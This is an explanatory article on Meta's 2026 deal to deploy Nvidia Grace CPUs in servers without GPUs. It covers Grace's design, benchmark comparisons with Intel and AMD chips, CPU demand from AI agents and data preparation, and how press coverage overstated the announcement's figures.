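# Meta's large-scale deployment of Nvidia Grace processors without GPUs

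## Server processors and their suppliers before the deal

In February 2026, Meta agreed to buy millions of chips from Nvidia over several years. The order covered GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models and on which Nvidia built its business. It also covered Grace, a general-purpose processor (CPU), for use in servers without GPUs. Until then, Nvidia had sold Grace almost only on modules that join it to a GPU, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market*. The deal put Nvidia in direct competition with Intel and AMD, which had long supplied most server CPUs.

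### What CPUs do in a data centre

A CPU has tens or hundreds of cores. Each core runs its own instructions and can branch at every step, depending on the data. A GPU applies one operation to thousands of numbers at once. AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, so they suit a GPU. Fetching a user's messages, checking who may see a photo or assembling a web page takes many short, different steps with a decision after each, which would leave most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle.

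*Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, a 2025 article by Meta engineers, describes what happens when a request from a user's phone reaches a data centre. A load balancer passes the request to one of more than half a million servers that run the front-end code. That code calls other services, reads from databases and caches (copies of often-used data held in memory), and may use an AI model to choose which posts or advertisements to show. Meanwhile, other servers process the day's logs, for example to update friend recommendations.

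These jobs differ in size. A web request takes roughly a billion instructions and a cache lookup roughly a thousand, according to *DCPerf* (Su, Dhanotia and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the test programs Meta uses to choose its CPUs. One cache server answers on the order of a million lookups a second. Yet Meta has kept to a single type of server, with one CPU in each, for all its computing outside AI, so a new CPU has to be reasonably good at all of that work.

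CPUs also prepare the data on which AI models train. For models that recommend posts and advertisements, this means reading raw logs, decompressing them, discarding most of the contents and turning the rest into the grids of numbers that a GPU needs. GPUs can do some of these steps, but their speed advantage varies. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a comparison at Meta, one Nvidia GPU was 11.9 times as fast as 20 CPU threads at one common operation and only 1.3 times as fast at another. A training job involves a great many such small operations, and starting each one on a GPU takes time.

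When Meta relied on the CPUs inside its GPU servers to prepare training data, the GPUs spent 56% of their cycles waiting for data. The company eliminated the wait by moving the work to separate CPU servers, using tens to hundreds of them for each training job. For some models, storing and preparing the data then took more power than the training itself. These are old measurements of old chips, but they show that Meta was already running large numbers of CPU servers solely to keep GPUs busy.

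### One turn of an AI agent

AI agents have added another kind of CPU work. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, using tools and running code. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe the system that Amazon uses to train agents that fix software. One turn of such an agent goes roughly like this:

1. The model, on a GPU, reads the task and the record of what the agent has done so far. It writes a command, for instance one that edits a file or runs a test.
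2. The agent's control program, on a CPU, picks the command out of the model's text and sends it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and software, which limits the damage that bad code can do.
3. A CPU runs the command in the sandbox. Listing some files takes milliseconds; compiling and testing a large program can take minutes.
4. The control program adds the output to the record and sends it back to the model, which writes the next command.

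The loop repeats until the model stops. During training, a second sandbox then tests the finished code, and the training program uses the result to adjust the model. Amazon's sandboxes run on CPU servers beside the GPU machines, and at the peak 11,858 sandboxes existed at once. In *Will NVIDIA's Meta Deal Ignite a CPU Supercycle?* (2026), Brendan Burke of Futurum, an advisory firm whose clients include technology companies, expected Meta's acquisition of the agent developer Manus to raise Meta's demand for CPUs. Each Manus agent writes and debugs code in its own virtual machine.

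With only one agent running, the GPU is idle while the CPU runs the agent's command. Operators therefore run many agents at once, so that the GPU can work on one while CPUs run commands for others. This keeps the GPU busy only if the CPUs can run commands as fast as the GPU writes them. If a GPU can write commands for 20 agents a second, and each command takes three seconds on one CPU core, 60 cores are needed to keep the GPU fully busy. With 40 cores, the CPUs finish only about 13 commands a second, and the GPU is idle a third of the time however many agents are running.

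Real systems vary a lot in how close they come to that point. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five kinds of agent. On a machine with an Intel CPU and a mid-range GPU, a coding agent spent 25% of its time running code on one set of problems and 38% on another. On a machine with a Grace CPU and a stronger GPU, the share rose to as much as 65% because the model finished its part sooner. A chemistry agent spent up to 88% of its time on CPU calculations. Several of the researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs. The team also used fairly small models, and a larger model takes longer to write each command, which would shrink the CPU's share.

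In the Amazon production runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, by contrast, the sandboxes spent 74–91% of their existence waiting for the model and cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. Because the CPUs are such a small part of the budget, letting GPUs idle for lack of them would waste money. CPU work did hold up Amazon's training at times. Running the tests on finished code took 8–11% of the time per training step, and 38% when the system ran two sets of tests.

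Faster cores speed up coding agents by much less than the increase in clock speed. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, replayed recorded coding tasks on a desktop Intel chip and raised its clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz. A single agent completed the CPU part of its tasks only 1.15 times as fast, and eight agents running at once completed theirs 1.34 times as fast. Giving one agent four cores instead of one sped it up by at most 5%. For coding, an operator therefore gains more from having enough cores for all its agents than from giving each agent better hardware. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents that search the web spend most of their time waiting for other people's servers, and a better CPU would not shorten that wait.

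### x86 and Arm

A CPU's instruction set is the list of basic operations it can perform, with a binary code for each. Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC server processors use the x86 instruction set. Grace uses the rival Arm set, which the company Arm owns and licenses to chipmakers. Arm also designs processor cores for them. A program in x86 code will not run directly on an Arm chip.

Programmers can move most x86 software to Arm by recompiling it, which translates the source code into Arm instructions. Some code also has to be partly rewritten because it ​names specific vector instructions, which add or multiply several numbers at once. Programmers sometimes use these instructions directly to make code faster. The x86 families are called SSE and AVX, and the main Arm family is called NEON. Their instructions do not match one for one, so programmers have to rewrite the parts of the code that use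 them.

On x86, one core's writes to memory reach the other cores in the order the core made them. Arm allows more reordering, so a program with a hidden timing fault can run correctly for years on x86 and then fail on Arm.

Google has published the best record of moving software from x86 to Arm. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the 38,156 changes that Google's engineers and tools made to its code and settings so that about 30,000 software packages could run on both. Build and configuration files accounted for 84% of the changes, and program code, where teams had expected a huge task, for only about 1%. Vector instructions and other chip-specific code accounted for 74 changes, and memory ordering for 12.

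The number of changes is a poor measure of the hours of work, since a one-line setting and a timing fault that takes a week to find each count once. Automatic tools made 95% of the build and configuration changes but none of the memory-ordering ones. Even so, the move was clearly feasible for a company that has its own source code and can rebuild everything from it. Google keeps nearly all its code in one shared repository, and so does Meta.

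### Who made server CPUs in 2025

Intel and AMD sold merchant processors, meaning chips that any buyer can order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bought those, but each had also designed an Arm server CPU for its own data centres (Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt). None of the three sold these chips to other data-centre operators, though customers could rent time on a Graviton server from Amazon.

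That left a gap for a merchant Arm processor, which the chip company Ampere had tried to fill. XPU.pub's *Adopting Grace, Meta is Nvidia’s First Major Server-Processor Customer* judged in 2026 that merchant Arm servers such as those with Ampere's chips had not caught on. This is probably partly because the natural first customers were the hyperscalers, which operate the largest data centres, and three of them had designed their own processors.

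Meta was the only big American hyperscaler without an Arm server CPU of its own, though it had designed an AI accelerator, MTIA. Every general-purpose server type that Su and colleagues list for 2018 to 2023 uses x86. In 2023 Meta began to design an Arm server around a chip from an outside supplier, and compared candidates from two vendors, mainly on performance per watt.

### Performance per watt

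Performance per watt is the work a machine completes per unit of time, divided by the electrical power it uses. For example, database servers that answer 100 million queries a second and draw 10 megawatts deliver 10 queries per second per watt. Servers with twice the performance per watt could answer the same number of queries using 5 megawatts, or twice as many using 10.

Meta cares about this ratio because its data centres are short of power. Su and colleagues explain that a CPU with a higher total cost can still be the better choice if the electricity it saves lets the company install more AI servers. Nvidia also promotes Grace for its power efficiency. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with hyperscalers, claimed twice the performance per watt on work such as running databases.

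What a doubling is worth depends on whether it refers to the chip or to the whole server, because a server also has to power its memory, storage, network card and fans. Su and colleagues measured how the power divides in Meta's production servers, as a share of what each server's design allows for:

| Part of the server | Share of designed power |
|---|---|
| CPU cores | 32% |
| Rest of the CPU chip | 26% |
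| Memory | 10% |
| Storage, network card, fans and other parts | 19% |

The servers thus drew 87% of their designed power on average, with the CPU chip using 58 percentage points and everything else using 29. Replacing the chip with one that does the same work on half the power, with no other changes, would cut the total from 87 to 58 points and raise the server's performance per watt by a factor of 1.5. The database in the example would then need about 6.7 megawatts rather than 5. A chip that comes with low-power memory, as Grace does, would save a little more.

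Meta compared two candidate Arm chips with its newest x86 server on performance per watt, counting the power of the whole server, and the results varied widely with the workload. The 72-core chip beat the x86 server by 25% overall. It was 92% ahead on large-scale data analysis but nearly level on a test modelled on Facebook's website. The 160-core chip fell 57% short of the x86 server, largely because its instruction cache (the fast memory that holds the code a core is about to run) was too small for the huge programs behind Meta's websites. The same chip did better than the x86 server on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard industry benchmark made up of much smaller programs.

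Meta chose the 72-core chip. Su and colleagues do not name its maker, but Grace also has 72 cores.

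## Grace from its design to 2025

Nvidia announced Grace, its first data-centre CPU, in 2021. In May 2022, the company presented two modules containing Grace at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Grace and Grace Hopper ‘Superchips’ for HPC and AI workloads* (2022). The Grace Hopper Superchip joins one Grace to one Nvidia Hopper GPU, while the Grace CPU Superchip joins two Grace chips and has no GPU. So Nvidia planned for GPU-free servers early on, although most buyers got Grace paired with a GPU, the use that had shaped much of its design.

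### Feeding the GPU

A GPU has its own very fast memory, but not much of it. The Grace Hopper machine tested in Phoronix's 2024 *NVIDIA GH200 CPU Performance Benchmarks Against AMD EPYC Zen 4* had 96 GB of GPU memory and 480 GB of CPU memory. If a large AI model doesn't fit in the 96 GB, the GPU has to draw on the CPU's memory as well. In most servers this data travels over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards, and the program has to manage the copying.

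Grace connects to the GPU through NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe. Nvidia gives the link's speed as 900 GB/s for both directions combined, seven times that of fifth-generation PCIe. At 450 GB/s in each direction, a GPU can fetch 90 GB in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds over PCIe. The two processors also share one set of memory addresses, so a program on the GPU can read a value in Grace's memory without copying it first.

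The Grace Hopper module has one CPU per GPU. The GB200 NVL72, a rack with GPUs of the later Blackwell generation, has 36 Grace CPUs and 72 GPUs, or one CPU for every two GPUs. The CPUs came with the rack, so sales of Grace followed the demand for GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Grace server CPU trades blows with AMD and Intel*, Nvidia did not sell single Grace chips in early 2024, so buyers who wanted only the CPU had to buy the two-chip module. Nvidia later added the Grace CPU C1, a single chip for servers without GPUs.

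### Cores, caches and the on-chip network

Grace has 72 Neoverse V2 cores on one die, a single piece of silicon. The largest x86 server chips combine several smaller dies in one package, which makes it easier to add cores, but cores on different dies take longer to exchange data. Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera*, timed these exchanges at the University of Bristol. On a 96-core chip from AMD's Turin generation, an exchange took about 27 nanoseconds between cores on the same die and 130 to 244 nanoseconds between cores on different dies. Grace has no such jump, and by the team's figures its average exchange time was about 17% shorter than that of an Intel Granite Rapids chip, which spreads its cores over three dies.

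Each Grace core has 64 KB of cache for instructions, 64 KB for data and 1 MB for both. All 72 cores share another 114 MB. A grid of links, which Nvidia calls the Scalable Coherency Fabric, carries data between the cores, the shared cache, the memory and the outside connections. It also keeps the caches consistent, so that when one core changes a value, the others do not keep using an old copy. Nvidia says the grid can carry 3.2 TB/s between its two halves, double the figure for traditional CPUs.

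Grace's cores also hold their clock speed under load. Laukemann, Wellein and Hager (2024), in *Microarchitectural comparison and in-core modeling of state-of-the-art CPUs*, ran heavy arithmetic on every core of three chips for several minutes. Grace stayed at 3.4 gigahertz. A 52-core Intel Sapphire Rapids chip, which can reach 3.8 gigahertz on a single core, dropped to 2.0 gigahertz when it used its widest vector instructions. A 96-core AMD Genoa chip dropped from 3.7 to 3.1 gigahertz.

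### Memory

Most servers use DDR5 memory on cards that plug into slots. Grace uses LPDDR5X, which Nvidia solders to the module next to the processor. Nvidia chose it mainly for power and speed, and says it delivers up to 500 GB/s on about 16 watts, roughly a fifth of the power DDR5 needs.

The maximum speed follows from two numbers:

memory bandwidth = width of the memory bus × transfers per second

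Grace has 32 memory channels, each 16 bits wide, so it moves 512 bits, or 64 bytes, per transfer. Moore and colleagues found the memory running at 8,532 million transfers a second, which gives a bandwidth of 546 GB/s.

Programs get somewhat less memory bandwidth. On STREAM, a test that does simple arithmetic on lists of numbers too long for the caches, Moore and colleagues measured 449 GB/s, and Laukemann and colleagues measured 467 GB/s. Nvidia claims that Grace achieves over 90% of its rated bandwidth on this test. The higher result is 91% of the 512 GB/s that Nvidia advertises but 86% of the theoretical 546 GB/s, so the claim is probably based on the advertised figure.

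Either way, Grace had well above the memory bandwidth of the x86 chips of its time. Laukemann and colleagues measured 273 GB/s on Sapphire Rapids and 360 GB/s on Genoa. Intel has since caught up. The Granite Rapids chip in the Bristol tests reached 553 GB/s, though it shares this among 96 cores. Grace had 6.2 GB/s per core, Granite Rapids 5.8 and Turin 3.5. The gap between Grace and Turin matches Nvidia's claim of up to 1.8 times the bandwidth per core.

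Grace also wastes less of its bandwidth when it writes. A core that writes to data outside its caches normally has to read the old contents from memory first, even if it will overwrite all of them, which doubles the traffic. Laukemann and colleagues filled a large block of memory with new values and counted the bytes that moved. Grace avoided all of the needless reads. Intel's chip avoided at most a quarter, and AMD's avoided them only when the program used special write instructions.

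Nvidia sells the GPU-free versions with several amounts of memory:

| | Grace CPU C1 | Grace CPU Superchip |
|---|---|---|
| Grace chips | 1 | 2 |
| Cores | 72 | 144 |
| Shared cache | 114 MB | 228 MB |
| Smaller memory options | 120 or 240 GB, up to 512 GB/s | 240 or 480 GB, up to 1,024 GB/s |
| Largest memory option | 480 GB, up to 384 GB/s | 960 GB, up to 768 GB/s |
| Power, including memory | 140–250 W | 500 W |

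The versions with the most memory have a quarter less memory bandwidth, so the two-chip module is not available with both 960 GB and the 1 TB/s that Nvidia advertises for it.

### What Grace gives up

Because the memory is part of the module, an operator has to choose the amount at purchase and cannot add more later. One Grace is also limited to 480 GB, while AMD (2024) gives a limit of 3 TB for its fourth-generation EPYC processors. Each server in Bristol's Isambard 3 supercomputer has 240 GB for 144 cores, or 1.7 GB per core. Green, Gilham and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the NVIDIA Grace Superchip in the HPE/Cray XD Isambard 3*, had to spread one protein simulation over at least two servers because it did not fit in the memory of one.

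Grace also has fewer cores than the largest x86 chips. AMD's fourth-generation EPYC has up to 128 cores, and Turin has up to 192. Each Grace core runs one thread (an independent stream of instructions) at a time, while most x86 server cores can run two, so that one can use the core while the other waits for data. Scientific programs lose little from having only one thread per core. Moore and colleagues found that the second thread made Intel's chip only about 5% faster on the programs that benefited at all. Databases and web servers tend to gain more because they spend more of their time waiting for memory.

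Grace's narrow vector units are a bigger handicap for heavy arithmetic. Each core has four 128-bit units, and each unit can do two 64-bit multiplications and two additions per cycle. That makes 16 operations per core per cycle, or 3.9 trillion per second for 72 cores at 3.4 gigahertz. The theoretical peak is 6.3 trillion for the Intel chip that Laukemann and colleagues tested and 8.5 trillion for the AMD chip. In their tests, Grace reached 3.8 trillion, Intel 3.5 trillion and AMD 5.1 trillion. The Intel chip lost much of the advantage of its wider units because it had to lower its clock speed to use them.

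### Nvidia's comparisons and AMD's reply

Nvidia has compared Grace with three generations of AMD's EPYC processors. Nvidia claimed up to 3.5 times the efficiency of Milan, which AMD had already replaced, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GH200 Grace-Hopper Superchip With 72 Core ARM CPU Tested*. It claimed 1.6 times the performance per watt of Genoa, Milan's successor, at packing and unpacking the messages that services send each other, 2 times on weather simulation and data analysis, and 3 times on searching large networks of linked data. In 2025 it claimed up to 3 times the performance per watt of Turin.

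For Genoa and Turin, Nvidia counted only the power of the CPU and its memory. It left out the fans, storage and network card.

AMD published its own tests in July 2024, using SPECpower, a standard benchmark that runs business transactions in Java and measures the power used by the whole server. A Grace CPU Superchip completed 13,218 operations per watt, less than half the 30,064 completed by a server with two of AMD's 96-core Genoa chips. Nvidia had tested the same model of AMD chip and reported that Grace was about twice as efficient.

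The different ways of counting power explain only a small part of this. In Meta's servers, halving the power used by the CPU and memory would still make the whole server about 1.6 times as efficient.

Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the choice of programs. Several of Nvidia's tests move large amounts of data between the memory and the cores, which suits Grace. Java transactions depend less on memory bandwidth and benefit from AMD's extra cores and threads. SPECpower also includes periods when the server is partly or completely idle, so a machine that draws a lot of power while doing little scores worse.

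Some of AMD's other tests are closer to the work of a company like Meta. AMD compared one 128-core EPYC 9754 with the two-chip Grace module:

| Program | Speed of one EPYC chip relative to two Grace chips |
|---|---|
| MySQL (database transactions) | 1.58 times |
| NGINX (web server) | 1.27 times |
| Memcached (cache) | 1.16 times |
| Redis (in-memory database) | 1.15 times |

The EPYC chip is rated at 360 watts without memory, and the Grace module at 500 watts including memory. AMD chose the programs and settings for these four tests and did not report how much power they used. Still, the results are a reason not to apply Nvidia's factor of two to databases and caches in general.

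Meta's own whole-server comparison came out between the two companies' claims, with the 72-core Arm chip that may have been Grace 25% ahead overall.

Nvidia also says Grace keeps about 80% of its performance when an operator lowers the chip's power limit from 250 to 150 watts. An operator short of power would get about a third more work per watt this way, but would need more chips to do the same total work.

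### What outside testers found

Grace does best on programs that spend most of their time moving data to and from memory. The clearest example is OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids. Green and colleagues found that it ran more than twice as fast on a two-chip Grace server as on a server with two 64-core Milan chips. On STREAM, a test of memory bandwidth, only an Intel chip with expensive high-bandwidth memory kept up with Grace. The team used the same compiler on every machine, which makes the comparison fairer, but the Genoa and Sapphire Rapids servers had only 64 cores each, against 144 for Grace.

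Banchelli, Vinyals-Ylla-Catala and colleagues (2024), in *NVIDIA Grace Superchip Early Evaluation for HPC Applications*, reported even larger gains. At the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's request, they ran five scientific programs on early Grace samples in an Nvidia-owned cluster. A Grace server was 4.0 to 6.5 times as fast as a server in the centre's existing supercomputer. However, the older server had 48 Intel Skylake cores and much slower memory, and one member of the team works for Nvidia. The result was useful to a centre deciding whether to replace its old machine, but it is weak evidence of how Grace compares with the x86 chips on sale at the time.

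Grace does worse on programs that can make full use of wide vector units, such as GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules. Green and colleagues found no clear lead for Grace on the larger of two GROMACS test cases, even against the 64-core servers, and suggested that the program's fairly new support for Arm may be part of the reason. In the Bristol tests of 2026, Granite Rapids ran CASTEP, which calculates the properties of materials, 2.34 times as fast as a single Grace, and Turin ran it 1.63 times as fast.

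*Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026) shows how much a comparison of Grace with Intel's Sapphire Rapids can depend on the number of cores in use. The test was HPL-MxP, which solves a large system of equations partly with low-precision arithmetic. One Sapphire Rapids core was 2.3 times as fast as one Grace core, but with all cores running, Grace's 144 cores nearly matched the Intel machine's 112, at 6,582 billion operations a second against 6,656 billion. Using all cores instead of one made Grace 82 times as fast and the Intel machine only 36 times as fast.

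Much of the code in a data centre uses few vector instructions, and Grace's cores look strong on such code. Laukemann and colleagues found that a Neoverse V2 core can start four ordinary additions or multiplications of decimal numbers per cycle, twice as many as the Intel and AMD cores. They expected this to help with typical data-centre software but did not run any. AMD's results for databases and web servers suggest that a chip with more cores and threads can more than make up the difference.

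Phoronix ran the broadest set of programs, testing the Grace half of a Grace Hopper module against 18 configurations of x86 and Ampere servers. On average, one Grace nearly matched Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, then a current top model. Tom's Hardware counted more individual wins for Grace than for the Intel chip or AMD's 128-core EPYC 9754, although both were faster overall. Such averages can slightly overstate Grace's performance, because testers may leave out software that runs badly on Arm. *NVIDIA GH200 Grace CPU vs. AMD EPYC 9005 Turin CPU Performance* (Larabel, 2024) used a reduced set of programs partly for that reason.

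By 2026 Grace was behind the newest x86 chips in raw speed. Moore and colleagues found that Intel's Granite Rapids was on average 1.72 times as fast as Grace across six scientific applications. Granite Rapids had a third more cores, so it was about 1.3 times as fast per core.

Few of these tests measured efficiency. In early 2024, Phoronix could not read the power consumption of its Grace system. In the later comparison with Turin, Larabel measured performance per watt but counted only the processors' power, not the whole servers'. Green and colleagues listed each chip's rated power but did not measure how much power the programs used. *First Impressions of the NVIDIA Grace CPU Superchip*, by researchers in Buffalo and Stony Brook, included only a brief estimate of energy efficiency. The whole-server measurements are the SPECpower scores that AMD cited and Meta's tests of a chip it did not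 name.

### Supercomputers without GPUs

Before Meta, the best-documented buyers of GPU-free Grace servers were supercomputing centres. The Isambard 3 supercomputer, in production since January 2025, has 384 servers, each with one two-chip Grace module, and 55,296 cores in total. *Early results from Isambard 3* (McIntosh-Smith and Green, 2025) gives its power as about 300 kilowatts. At their rated 500 watts each, the Grace modules would use 192 kilowatts of that, leaving about a third for everything else.

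Barcelona Supercomputing Center built a slightly larger system, with 408 servers and 58,752 cores according to *MareNostrum 5 NG-GRACE*. Two American machines, Vista in Texas and Venado at Los Alamos National Laboratory, combine GPU-free Grace servers with Grace Hopper ones.

These were small orders by Nvidia's standards. Isambard 3 and the Barcelona system together contain 1,584 Grace chips, as many as 44 NVL72 racks.

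They did show that outside users could run a wide range of software on Grace. AMD had reported that its engineers could not compile GROMACS without changing the source code, and that components OpenFOAM needed did not compile at all. The Bristol team ran both programs, and the Barcelona team had compiled OpenFOAM with three different compilers in 2023. But at Bristol, most compilers other than the open-source GCC caused trouble, and a fault in the Linux version on Isambard 3 affected how Arm machines managed their memory. The Barcelona team had to make small changes to three of its five programs.

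## What Nvidia and Meta announced in February 2026

On 17 February 2026, Nvidia published a press release about a multiyear partnership with Meta covering several generations of chips. According to the release, the companies were "continuing to partner" on the use of Grace for Meta's production applications, meaning the software behind its live services. They called this the first large-scale Grace-only deployment. They were also collaborating on Vera, Grace's successor, with "the potential for large-scale deployment in 2027".

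Besides the CPUs, Meta would deploy millions of GPUs from Nvidia's current Blackwell and upcoming Rubin generations and connect its servers with Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches. It would also use Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, for AI features in WhatsApp.

In its own post about the partnership, Meta (2026) mentioned the GPUs' platform, the switches and WhatsApp, but not Grace. The only reference to CPUs was in a quotation from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Meta expected "substantial improvements in performance per watt" from Nvidia's technology as a whole, but gave no figure. It referred readers to Nvidia's newsroom for details, and nearly all the detail about Grace came from Nvidia.

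### Servers already running

Some coverage described the Grace-only servers as planned. Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026), for instance, reported that Meta was planning to rely on Grace in standalone computers for the first time. But the word "continuing" in the press release suggests an earlier start, and The Register reported that Grace-only systems were already running at scale.

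Meta's choice of a 72-core Arm chip for the server it began designing in 2023 would also fit an earlier start. Before the announcement, though, Meta was known to use Grace chips only in GPU racks. Briefly's *Meta and Arm partner to optimize AI software for Nvidia CPUs*, an excerpt from an earlier story in The Register, describes Meta's Arm cores as parts of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. "Continuing" could refer to those racks, but given The Register's later report, it more likely means that Meta had installed GPU-free servers before either company announced them.

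The companies did not disclose how many Grace-only servers Meta already had or how many more it intended to buy, so the announcement may have included less new CPU business than it seemed to.

The wording on Vera was much weaker than on Grace. Nvidia's Ian Buck told reporters that Meta had run some of its work on Vera and that the results looked "very promising", but he gave no numbers. Several outlets presented this and the "potential" for 2027 as a firm plan. CNBC's *Meta expands Nvidia deal to use millions of AI chips* (2026) reported that Meta planned to deploy Vera CPUs in 2027, and Global Finance's *Nvidia-Meta Pact Signals New AI Era Of Scale* said they "will be implemented" that year. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production* was more careful, saying that large Vera-only deployments could begin as soon as 2027.

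Part of the confusion probably comes from the name Vera Rubin, which Nvidia uses for systems that combine Vera CPUs with Rubin GPUs. Meta had committed to buying those systems, so it was already going to receive Vera chips, but buying Vera servers without GPUs was still only a possibility.

### "Millions" of chips and $135 billion

The press release refers to "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, but the companies gave no number for the CPUs. *Meta's new deal with Nvidia buys up millions of AI chips* (Bonifield, 2026) nevertheless reported millions of Grace and Vera CPUs as well as GPUs. Morra's headline, *NVIDIA to Supply Millions of GPUs and CPUs to Meta*, also grouped GPUs and CPUs under "millions". SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that Meta would buy millions of GPUs and "a similar number" of Grace CPUs. The release does not support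 that claim, which is one of the most specific in the coverage.

Meta could receive millions of Nvidia CPUs without buying any standalone ones, because an NVL72 rack has one CPU for every two GPUs. Four million GPUs in such racks would come with two million CPUs. Those CPUs support the GPUs and do not replace Intel or AMD processors in ordinary servers. On Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), eight days after the announcement, Huang again mentioned millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs but gave no number for "NVIDIA CPUs". The first indication of scale came in July, when Buck said Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of standalone Grace servers across all customers.

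The companies did not disclose a price either. The $135 billion figure in many stories was the top of Meta's spending plan for all of 2026, which South (2026), in *Meta Just Handed AMD a Deal That Should Terrify Nvidia*, gives as $115 billion to $135 billion. Meta had published that plan in January, before the deal, and it also covered buildings and other suppliers' equipment. The headline of de Boer's *NVIDIA’s Deal With Meta* describes a $135 billion bet on standalone Grace CPUs, a figure that is far too high.

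Ben Bajarin, a chip analyst at the consultancy Creative Strategies, told CNBC that the deal was "certainly in the tens of billions of dollars". His estimate covered the whole deal, including the GPUs, and how much of the money was for Grace is unknown. A contract lasting several years could reach tens of billions without any increase in Meta's purchases. Meta accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Bloomberg, and Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026 was $68 billion. If the 9% held for that quarter, Meta was already spending about $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year.

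### What Meta runs on Grace

"Production applications" could mean almost anything at Meta, from the Facebook website to the systems that bill advertisers. Buck was more specific in Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026), where he mentioned databases and "high-intensity data processing back-end operations". Back-end programs store and process data for other programs, and users never deal with them directly.

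In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'* (2026), Buck said customers had used standalone Grace servers for "backend, data-rich operations, like the data processing", not as web servers or as cheap cores to rent out in the cloud. He was speaking of Nvidia's customers in general, so this is only indirect evidence about Meta. But it fits Meta's own tests, in which the 72-core Arm chip did far better on data analysis than on website code. Those results would give Meta good reason to start with data processing.

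Other accounts emphasized the CPUs' use in AI. Bajarin told CNBC that the standalone CPUs were designed for AI agents and inference (running trained AI models) and would work alongside Nvidia's GPU racks. Axios' *Meta to buy millions more chips from Nvidia* (2026) described the CPUs as chips "used to run AI rather than train AI" and took the purchase as a sign of a shift from training to inference. On the earnings call, Huang listed the CPUs with the GPUs and switches as equipment for both training and inference.

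These descriptions overlap, because preparing the data for a training job is back-end data processing. Meta has long used separate CPU servers for this work, so an order for CPUs is poor evidence of a move away from training.

Grace may well be running code for Meta's agents, but Bajarin was only describing what the chips are good for, whereas Buck was describing what customers had done with them. If Grace is the chip in the server that Meta began designing in 2023, agents are unlikely to have been the original purpose, since few companies were running them at scale then.

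### Twice the performance per watt

According to The Decoder, Buck told The Register that Grace can "deliver 2x the performance per watt on those back end workloads". Reuters paraphrased him as saying that Grace had shown it could use half the power for some common tasks, such as running databases. He probably meant the same result both times, but the two claims are equivalent only if Grace does the work as fast as the other chip. At half the power and 80% of the speed, for example, its performance per watt would be only 1.6 times as high.

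Some outlets changed the claim when they repeated it. Global Finance left out the reference to power and wrote that the chips were designed to deliver twice the performance of other CPUs. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta "is seeing gains of up to 2x". Buck may have told The Register this, but in the remarks quoted by The Decoder, he described what Grace can do, not what Meta had measured.

Nvidia had also used this number before the deal, when it advertised the single-chip Grace CPU C1 as having twice the energy efficiency of unnamed "traditional CPUs". Buck may have had new results from Meta that happened to match, or he may have been repeating Nvidia's usual figure.

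To check the claim, an outsider would need at least three details that the reports do not give:

- **The other chip.** Nearly any new chip would do well against one of Meta's x86 servers from 2018. Twice the performance per watt of the best x86 chip on sale in 2026 would be a far greater achievement.
- **The program.** "Databases" includes systems that record one small transaction after another and systems that scan huge tables to produce a report. Scanning depends much more on memory bandwidth, where Grace is strong.
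- **What the power figure includes.** A doubling at the chip would come to only about 1.5 times for one of Meta's whole servers.

Whether Buck's claim holds could depend on the choice of database alone. In AMD's 2024 test with MySQL, a database for transactions, one 128-core EPYC chip was 1.58 times as fast as a module with two Grace chips. If the Grace module drew its rated 500 watts, the EPYC chip and its memory would have had to draw about 1,580 watts for Grace to have twice the performance per watt. The EPYC chip is rated at 360 watts. Even if the Grace module drew half its rated power, the EPYC chip and its memory would have had to draw 790 watts. Buck's claim therefore very probably does not hold for MySQL against that chip, though Grace's exact efficiency on MySQL can't be determined without measured power.

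For data analysis the claim looks much better. If the 72-core chip that Su and colleagues tested was Grace, its 92% lead in performance per watt on that work is almost exactly what Buck described. Its lead on other work was much smaller, and the savings would differ accordingly. The table shows how much power the Arm servers would need to do work that takes 10 megawatts on the x86 servers:

| Work | Performance per watt relative to the x86 server | Power needed |
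|---|---|---|
| Large-scale data analysis | 1.92 times | 5.2 MW |
| All tests combined | 1.25 times | 8.0 MW |
| Website code | About the same | About 10 MW |

Meta could therefore get close to Buck's figure by giving Grace only the work that suits it, but would save much less by replacing x86 servers everywhere. These measurements predate the deal. The day after the announcement, XPU.pub was more cautious than Buck, writing that Grace can match the performance and power efficiency of AMD's EPYC "in some cases". This was a general judgement, made without new tests.

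### The word "first"

Nvidia and Meta claimed the first large-scale Grace-only deployment. The claim would be false without the word "large-scale", because Isambard 3 and other supercomputers already had GPU-free Grace servers, and Nvidia had promoted the use of Grace in storage systems by WEKA and Supermicro.

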